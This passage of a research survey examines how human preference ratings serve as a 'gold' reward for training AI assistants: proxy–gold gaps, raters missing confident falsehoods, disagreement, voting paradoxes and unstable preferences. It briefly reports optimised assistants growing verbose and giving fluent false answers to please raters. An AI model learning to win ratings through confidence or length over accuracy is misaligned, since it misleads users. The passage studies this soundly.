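These tests only reweighted existing responses. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small model on preference pairs and used its new probabilities to reweight a fixed set of responses. The gain was about half that from reweighting directly by the proxy at the same KL distance. A reward model supplied the gold scores, so the experiment is weak evidence about human ratings.

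Experiments with people show that the gap between proxy and gold can be measured even if open-ended requests have no true reward, provided that gold means the expected rating under a stated procedure. The gap is then an ordinary statistical quantity. OpenAI's raters and the AlpacaFarm crowdworkers revealed it under heavy optimisation, and PACE can forecast the human gain under very gentle optimisation. The forecast needs only 300 more judgements, a second rating for each of 300 responses. Choi and colleagues add that a change in the human target requires a new calibration, as one would expect if each procedure has its own expected rating.

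### Whether the average is the right target

Raters can be wrong in ways that averaging doesn't correct, which is a good reason to want another gold reward. Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had several models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked responses that contained false statements, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Excluding refusals, the percentages of responses marked as containing a factual error were as follows.

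| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only 300 responses across five styles, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for that. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, which probably partly explains why they contained fewer errors.

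Overall scores have a similar weakness. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality and assertiveness, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This does not prove that assertiveness raised the scores, since better responses may also sound more assertive. But Hosking and colleagues found that a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. Training an assistant on such scores would encourage confident answers more than fact-checking.

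The AlpacaFarm crowdworkers chose the longer response 62% of the time and favoured responses with lists 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning on their preferences more than doubled the average length of the assistant's answers, from 278 characters to over 600. When asked who made Berlin, the trained assistant gave a long, fluent history that credited Otto von Bismarck and wrongly called him a mayor instead of chancellor of Germany.

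If 400 raters all trust a confident falsehood, their average rating is a very precise measure of how convincing it is. Under classical test theory, their failure to spot the falsehood is not an error, because it is part of the procedure's expected rating. Calling it an error requires a standard outside the ratings, such as a reference book.

The obvious reply is to improve the procedure, and Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with better incentives. They had told the crowdworkers who looked for errors to use Wikipedia or Google, but checking takes time, and they paid 60 pence for each pair of responses. This change would probably help with facts, and researchers could test that by comparing the new ratings with facts they had looked up.

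There is no such check for the letter to a former partner. Raters might prefer the brisk reply because it sounds sure of itself. That preference might reflect the same bias that made crowdworkers miss false statements, or it might be good judgement, since a person in distress may need someone to sound sure. Two rating procedures could disagree about this, and collecting more ratings under either would not settle which one to use. If most readers find a poem moving, however, it's hard to see what fact they could have overlooked, and the average rating looks more like part of what makes the poem good than like an estimate of something else.

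The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1888 treating "the mean judgement of competent critics as the true judgment". That average depends on who counts as competent. In both experiments with human raters, the researchers judged competence largely by how much the raters agreed with them. OpenAI's team kept raters who agreed with them often enough, and Dubois and colleagues chose the 16 of 34 candidates who best matched the researchers' answers to 25 test questions. This is a sensible way to exclude careless people, but it also excludes careful people with different tastes, so the resulting average is closer to the researchers' opinion than the phrase "human preference" suggests.

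An average can also hide a split among the remaining raters. The brisk reply could have an expected rating of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 whether most people rated it near 60 or half gave it 40 and the other half 80.

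## When raters disagree

Suppose one rater gives the brisk reply about the letter 40 points and another gives it 80. The reply may deserve about 60, with both raters misjudging it, in which case more ratings will bring the average closer to the truth. Or the raters may have different standards, and each score may be right by the standard of the rater who gave it. The average would then be a score that neither rater thinks is right.

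Developers have mostly treated disagreement as error. They commonly train reward models on the majority's choice for each pair and discard the minority's. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used software to flag choices that looked wrong in public sets of comparisons, and estimated that the share of "noise" ranged from very little to nearly half. Choices that were wrong half the time would contain no information, so an estimate near half suggests that something besides error is involved. Such software typically flags choices that clash with the pattern in the rest of the data, which can reflect minority tastes as well as mistakes.

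### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated why raters disagree, using two collections of comparisons. Most of the requests came from real users and were open-ended. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses, four raters per pair marked one response as slightly or much better, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a rater's two scores as a preference.

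A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless none of them had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so people who used it saw less disagreement than there had been.

The researchers also calculated a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which compares raters' agreement with what chance would produce. It places verdicts on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" and squares the distance between two raters' verdicts, so that a large disagreement counts for much more than a small one. Then

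kappa = 1 − (average squared distance) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the squared distances were 73% and 61% of the size expected by chance.

Low agreement does not show which explanation is right. If every pair had a correct answer and each of four raters independently missed it 12% of the time, they would still split on about 40% of pairs. Mistakes are a less convincing explanation when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Such pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

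Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten kinds. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
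| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Disagreements over factual mistakes fit the noise explanation best. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a rater's view of whether a response is correct almost perfectly matches their view of its overall quality. So when two raters disagree about a response that contains a false statement, one of them probably didn't notice it and would change their verdict if someone pointed it out. But two people can also notice the same error and weigh it differently. A wrong date may ruin an answer for a history student and hardly matter to someone who wanted the general story, and neither can look up how much it should matter.

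Length is the most common cause of disagreement, and in these cases it is hard to show that either rater made a mistake. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. A rater who wants a quick answer and a rater who wants help thinking can both understand the responses perfectly and still disagree about which is better.

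Unclear requests are a different case, because each reading may have a right answer. When a user asked an assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one response described itself as a server and the other imitated the program's command prompt. Even a question that sounds factual can be unclear. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. A response that gives both dates might satisfy everyone.

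More information from the user would remove some of this disagreement. Raters who prefer the brisk reply about the letter may be imagining someone who has already decided to write. An assistant could ask the user, but the common practice of scoring responses with a language model discourages this. Zhang and colleagues found that, on unclear requests, a language model judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification.

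In creative writing, it is hard to say what counts as a mistake. One user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and raters disagreed about which of two attempts was better. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared stories by different models, and their agreement on which they preferred overall was about 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With agreement that low, the average preference between two stories is little help in predicting which one the next reader will prefer.

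Disagreements about refusals involve moral views. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejected the idea and the other offered some. Raters who split over these responses probably have different standards, but this does not show that both standards are right. Someone who thinks hitting animals is wrong will say that the other rater's standard is mistaken, and counting raters cannot settle which standard is right.

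The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses. They agreed fairly well about the causes, but one can find a plausible reason for almost any choice, including a careless one. A better test is whether a rater's disagreement with the group repeats. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports such a test for judgements about emotional situations, not assistants' responses. It split each person's ratings into two random halves and measured how the person departed from the consensus in each. These departures correlated at 0.659 between the halves, compared with about zero when the raters' identities were shuffled. Random slips would not repeat like that, so most of this disagreement was probably real. The same test on advice or poems would help to show how much of the disagreement there is noise.

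Some splits may also exaggerate how much people disagree. A rater who would be happy with either response still has to pick one if the form doesn't allow ties. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes this effect from rater error. Chua and colleagues avoided forcing a choice by asking 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority.

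That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of responses overall. If every verdict had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority accepted. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that the rival responses made sense from different points of view. But the experiment does show that there is often a single winner only because raters were asked to choose one.

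### Reward models hide the split

If half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, a reward model ought to give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models usually don't. One model, trained to predict helpfulness scores from the raters' combined verdicts, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most saw a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34, closer to agreement than to a tie. Training on every individual verdict instead of the majority verdict did not solve the problem.

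The researchers also tested whether a small gap between scores predicted that raters would disagree. For the standard models, it was slightly worse than guessing. Language models acting as judges also failed to reflect disagreement. On MultiPref, one picked a winner about as often when people diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). An experimenter who uses such a judge as the gold reward will therefore see clear winners where people are divided. An assistant trained on its verdicts will learn one side's preferences about length and format as if everyone shared them.

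### Whether different rankings fit into one score

When raters have different standards, a developer may not be able to combine their preferences into a single gold reward, because a group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each rater's are consistent. Suppose three raters rank three responses as follows.

- Rater 1: A > B > C
- Rater 2: B > C > A
- Rater 3: C > A > B

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. As with the three poems earlier, no set of scores can match all three majorities. Each response wins three of its six comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score.

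This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in the eighteenth century. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, a score that ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair exists exactly when there is no cycle. The result holds whatever formula connects the score to people's choices.

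How often cycles occur depends heavily on what one assumes about people. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among those rankings produce a cycle. They also proved that, with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that raters' rankings are independent and random, either with all rankings equally likely or with some responses tending to rank higher than others within fixed limits.

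Real raters agree more than this. Nearly everyone would put a response that repeats "Javascript" below either reply about the letter. Some disagreements also need not produce majority cycles. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that these cycles cannot arise among an odd number of people if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Length, the most common cause of disagreement in the table, may work like this, since one person wants about 50 words and another about 300. Poems that differ in rhyme, wit and feeling do not lie along a single line.

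A cycle also matters less if it doesn't involve the best response. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them. A developer who only wants the winner can choose the fourth. They also proved that, under similar assumptions about random rankings, such an overall winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows.

Cycles are easy to find in practice, given enough comparisons. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports them in 51 of the 57 subjects of a well-known test of language models, but the "voters" were measures such as accuracy and running time. The result is therefore little evidence of how often groups of people form cycles, though it does suggest that someone who compares responses by counting how many qualities favour each one could end up with a cycle.

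### Counting votes and adding up benefits

Even without a cycle, someone has to decide how to turn many preferences into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward modelling already contains such a decision. If raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough of their choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average share of the votes against the others.

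The order in which a reward model ranks two responses can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. With only these two responses in the data, A scores higher. Now add C, a clumsier version of B, so that the 60% rank A > B > C and the other 40% rank B > C > A. A wins 60% of the votes against both B and C, so it averages 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70%. The reward model now ranks B above A, although 60% of people still prefer A to B.

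Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would rank first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that standard training gives raters this incentive to misreport. The example gives little sign that a reward model's ranking of A and B reflects a fact about them that holds whatever else is in the data.

Some dependence of this kind is hard to avoid. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all three of these requirements: follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair only by how people rank that pair, and avoid giving one person the final say in every case. The Borda count does not meet the second requirement.

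Rankings also leave out how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant to help with college admissions, using feedback from customers who are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the grant.

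Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from response A and nothing from B, while 40% gain nothing from A and 5 from B. A wins the vote by 60 to 40, but the average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for B. If the minority gained only 0.5 from B, B's average benefit would fall to 0.2, yet the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone. Standard training does recover it when individual benefits are spread around the average in the same way for every response, which roughly means that disagreement resembles noise. It can fail when the disagreement has a pattern.

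People's inconsistency helps a little. Someone who barely cares chooses almost at random, while someone who cares a lot nearly always makes the same choice, so the proportions contain some information about strength of feeling. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far this goes. They score benefits from 0 to 1 and assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry formula of their own, with a number β that sets how reliably the person picks the more beneficial response. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

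(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

The guarantee is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. It gets worse as raters become more reliable, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care.

An example with β = 5 shows why. Of 1,000 people, 25 gain 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. The remaining 975 gain nothing from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. When the special response is compared with another, the 25 choose it about 99% of the time and the 975 choose it about 49% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half the votes overall. Any two of the other responses also split the votes evenly. With one comparison per person, the special response therefore looks like the others, although its average benefit is 0.025 and theirs is less than 0.01.

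Standard RLHF can do considerably worse than this limit, especially when training must keep the assistant close to its starting model. Gölz and colleagues write that RLHF fits the reward of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. They found that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in a vote. For the three raters whose preferences form a circle, it gives each response a third of the time.

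These are worst cases and do not show how much benefit an ordinary assistant loses. They also assume that average benefit is the right goal, which requires one person's gain of 5 to be five times another's gain of 1. Many people would want the Pell Grant information to win on these grounds, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving weight to the most extreme preferences can be dangerous. The result shows only that if the true reward is average benefit, raters' comparisons are not enough to find it.

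### What could replace a single score

One reply is to give each user their own gold reward. In the example with benefits of 1 and 5, an assistant that gave A to the 60% and B to the 40% would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, more than any single response could. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that does this for groups of users, including overlapping ones. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, which draws everyone's response from the same mixture. But if the assistant's information about users doesn't help predict their preferences, the limit that Gölz and colleagues found still applies.

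Learning the preferences of individuals has proved difficult. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared shared and personal reward models on PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from 75 countries. With small models, a single shared Bradley-Terry model predicted a user's choice 63.3% of the time. Three earlier personalised models scored 57% to 58%, and a fourth did about as well as the shared one. P-GenRM, which writes a description of the user and a set of criteria before it scores a response, made a modest gain over the shared model, reaching 65.3%, or 68.1% with extra computation.

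Lack of data is probably part of the reason. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) kept 1,287 PRISM users, who had six conversations each on average. People's standards seem to be fairly few, which might help. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), people who were given 21 kinds of preference to explain others' choices picked "other reasons" only about 8% of the time, though they were guessing at those people's motives.

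Under a personal gold reward, a response has a true score only for a particular person. That person must also have a settled preference, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues one should check before combining anyone's answers. Some responses also affect others besides the user. For example, a user may like advice on disciplining a pet even if it is bad for the pet.

Another approach keeps a shared reward model but has it predict a spread of scores for each response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their models predicted raters' preferences about as well as standard reward models did. They were also better than chance, though far from perfect, at detecting the pairs on which raters disagreed. A developer could use such a model to remove those pairs from a test, or to have the assistant offer more than one kind of answer.

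A spread of scores is harder to learn from comparisons than a single score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. For example, averages of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give the first response a 76% chance of winning, and so do averages of 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 2. Fang and colleagues solve this by labelling whether a response clears a low and a high quality threshold. They took the labels from other reward models and language-model judges, so the solution again relies on something like a gold model.

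*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward functions instead of one. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, then functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. The functions need not correspond to real groups of people, because different populations can produce the same anonymous comparisons. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair among A, B and C. Half of them might rank A > B > C and half C > B > A, so nobody ranks B first. Or all six rankings might be equally common, and a third of raters rank B first.

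Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers or a consensus, letting them choose a reward function that suits them, or picking one at random in proportion to its weight. They prefer a few reward functions to one for each user, partly because they worry that extreme personalisation would create echo chambers.

A spread of scores describes disagreement but doesn't settle which response to favour. Siththaranjan and colleagues show how much that further choice can matter. They trained reward models on a mixture of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A standard model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that predicted a spread did so 32% of the time when answers were ranked by average score, but only 13% when they were ranked by the bottom 1% of the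 spread. The safer result came from giving priority to the harsher standard, which is a value judgement.

The remaining reply is to choose an aggregation rule openly, as a country chooses an electoral system. We can extend the earlier example of responses A and B with a compromise, D, which gives everyone a benefit of 0.9.

| Response | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Average benefit | Lowest benefit |
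|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting selects A, which beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Maximising the average gain selects B, and maximising the smallest gain selects D. All three rules have serious defenders, and none depends on a factual error about how the responses affect people.

Choosing a rule makes the gold reward definite, so researchers can measure a proxy against it if they can collect the information the rule needs. Majority voting needs only comparisons, while the other two rules need some measure of how much people benefit. But the reward is then true only relative to the chosen rule. A developer who trains for A and a critic who would have preferred D can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which response should have scored higher.

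## When one person's preference is unstable

A personal gold reward requires a person with a settled preference, but the same person may give a different answer tomorrow, or even today if the question is asked in another form. Researchers have studied such changes for about sixty years, mostly with opinion polls and gambles.

### Opinions and preferences that form on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many people had answered without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this also happens when raters score assistants. They cite later research suggesting that people answer without an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid seeming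 ignorant, and that poll results change greatly when "I don't know" is an option.

People can also form a preference while they answer a question about it, which psychologists call a constructed preference. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) introduces the idea with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." If preferences are like the third umpire's pitches, a person has no preference to report until someone asks.

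Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance: equivalent ways of asking should give the same order of preference. Someone who prefers the brisk reply about the letter should choose it when shown both replies together and score it higher when shown each separately. If the two methods give different results, the question of which reply this person prefers has no single answer.

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested procedure invariance with gambles, including in one test on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other was a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% set a higher price for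 the long shot. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

Such a player can lose money without gambling. Suppose she values the long shot at 15 chips and the safer bet at 8, but prefers the safer bet in a direct choice. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 15 chips, lets her exchange it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 8. She is 7 chips poorer and has no bet, and the experimenter can start again. Some participants stuck to their answers even when doing so repeatedly lost them money.

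Reversals probably happen because people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and then don't lower it enough for the poor odds. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Asking for a price seems to make people give more weight to whatever is already in dollars.

Economists tried hard to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections and designed a study to address them, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, they disappeared only in later market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A rater comparing two poems normally gets no feedback and faces no penalty.

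### Scoring and choosing

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found a similar conflict in judgements of an assistant's responses. Some crowdworkers scored single responses from 1 to 7, while others compared responses in pairs and could call them equal. The researchers turned the scores into preferences, so that a response with a 5 beat one with a 4. The two methods gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs.

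This figure overstates the conflict, because in most of these cases one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in about 14% of all pairs, which is still a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

It also does not show that individuals contradicted themselves, since 13 people scored the responses and another 13 compared them. Some of the conflict must be ordinary disagreement between people. But when GPT-3.5-Turbo did both jobs, the methods gave different results for 58% of pairs and opposite winners for 9%, so a single judge can produce the same pattern. In one of the human examples, people who compared two responses liked one because it was dense and found the other dull, while people who scored them separately marked the first one down for being dense. As with the gambles, the form of the question may have changed which features people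 noticed.

The choice of method can also change which assistant seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, all from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses and measured how much this raised the assistant's win rate against an older OpenAI model. When people judged the results by comparing responses, the gain was 11.2 percentage points with the model trained on comparisons and 5.3 with the model trained on scores. When people scored the responses separately, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively. That difference is too small to mean much, but the model trained on comparisons no longer had a clear advantage.

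### The same rater twice

To find out whether individuals contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets. The first, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), is a collection of conversations in which participants scored the responses of several assistants by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

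The researchers used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning. They kept pairs that the same person had scored and whose similarity was above a threshold, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Neither percentage is a good measure of how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had exactly the same prompt and response, and people may have had good reason to score different responses differently. An appendix that applies the same threshold reports 43,933 similar pairs and an inconsistency rate of 54.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the main figure.

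PluriHarms has no repeated prompts. The 673 cases come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and for four of these pairs the researchers themselves thought one prompt deserved a higher harm score. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the reworded version mentioned maximising power output, and someone who knew little about reactors might have taken it for an ordinary engineering question. The difference in scores may therefore reflect a misread prompt rather than unstable views about harm.

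For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers sorted the cases by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
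| Faulty measurement | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind at the time. Creative writing can have the same problem. One user asked for a small story about chicken and dumplings, got advice on writing a cookbook, and scored it both 100 and 50. The researchers could think of no preference that would explain the scores for the greeting.

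This reasoning makes the sorting results less informative than they look. The researchers put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like under "no opinion", but they sorted them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so, as they acknowledge, the table does not show how common each cause is among all ratings.

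The way PRISM collected scores suggests other explanations. Participants scored up to four responses together at the start of a conversation and two at a time after that. Someone with a clear preference each time might use the slider to spread the responses out, giving the greeting 100 beside worse replies and 10 beside better ones.

After the opening turn, both responses came from the same model, so they could be identical. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a thank-you message that mentions the user's investments, with scores of 100 and 50. The participant more likely saw two copies side by side than had the same exchange twice. If so, the 50-point gap is odd, but it isn't a change of mind over time.

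### Harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect group verdicts. For each rater in PluriHarms, they measured how much the scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation among random sets of that person's scores. They then drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if a majority scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

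That figure seems to combine two tests. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28, or just under 19%. Filtering out the less consistent half alone changed about 11% of the verdicts. Many of the prompts were borderline by design, so their verdicts could flip easily.

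The measure may not capture inconsistency. A careful rater who gives a mild question about self-harm a 10 and an alarming one a 90 will have widely varying scores on that theme, while someone who gives every question on it a 90 will look consistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters for borderline prompts, but they are weak evidence that the excluded raters had no real views.

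PluriHarms also asks people how harmful a request is without showing them a response to it. Someone could be unsure how harmful a request is and still know which of two responses would help them more. For open-ended help, it is more informative to show people the same two responses twice and see whether they make the same choice.

### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

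They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They chose it again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had first called it only "slightly better".

With so few people and comparisons, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as failing to repeat the preference, so complete reversals may have been rarer than the figures suggest. Still, participants failed to repeat even their strong preferences about a quarter of the time.

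People may still have a preference even when their choices change. Random-utility models, such as Bradley-Terry, treat each choice as a stable tendency plus chance. In these models, someone who picks A 75% of the time has a real but weak preference for A, and their choices on two separate occasions would match 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. If people chose their preferred option 80% of the time in every comparison, their choices would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which is the observed figure. The tendency could serve as a gold reward for one person, much as the expected rating does for a group.

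But the same 68% could come from a mixture of settled preferences and guesses. Suppose people had a completely settled preference in 36% of comparisons and chose effectively at random in the other 64%. Their choices in two rounds would match 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of the time. A third round would not help distinguish the two explanations, because under both, all three answers would agree in 52% of comparisons. A fourth round would help, because the answers would split two and two in about 15% of comparisons if people chose their preferred response 80% of the time in every comparison, and in 24% if the mixture were right.

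Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak tendency can be sensible to train on. They object that random-utility models don't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from answers that depend on irrelevant features such as wording.

When a person has no preference between two responses, their verdict may be random, and random verdicts can teach a reward model a false rule. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed half the choices in a large set of comparisons, which removed all information about what people preferred. Reward models trained on the result still tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score.

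The dependence on wording and format is the more serious problem. Suppose someone picks a brisk reply over a warm one 75% of the time when the two appear as a pair, but gives the warm one the higher score 75% of the time when they appear separately. These two stable tendencies conflict, and more answers won't show which one is right, as with any two rating procedures. Some changes of procedure do seem harmless. For example, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no overall bias towards the first or second response in a pair.

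### Choices that someone secretly swaps

Wu also ran an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with another. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses. For half of the pairs, after they chose, Wu showed them a new page with a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain why. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

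Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had chosen an answer explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer instead, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

These people may still have had a preference to begin with. Noticing a swap requires remembering which response one chose, and a person can forget that and still prefer it. The participants saw only one response on the page, with a statement that it was theirs. Nine people who had objected to none of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some had noticed and kept quiet.

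Their explanations also contain traces of the original choice. Wu had language models judge which response each explanation was about, then checked the results by hand.

| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fitted the response they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
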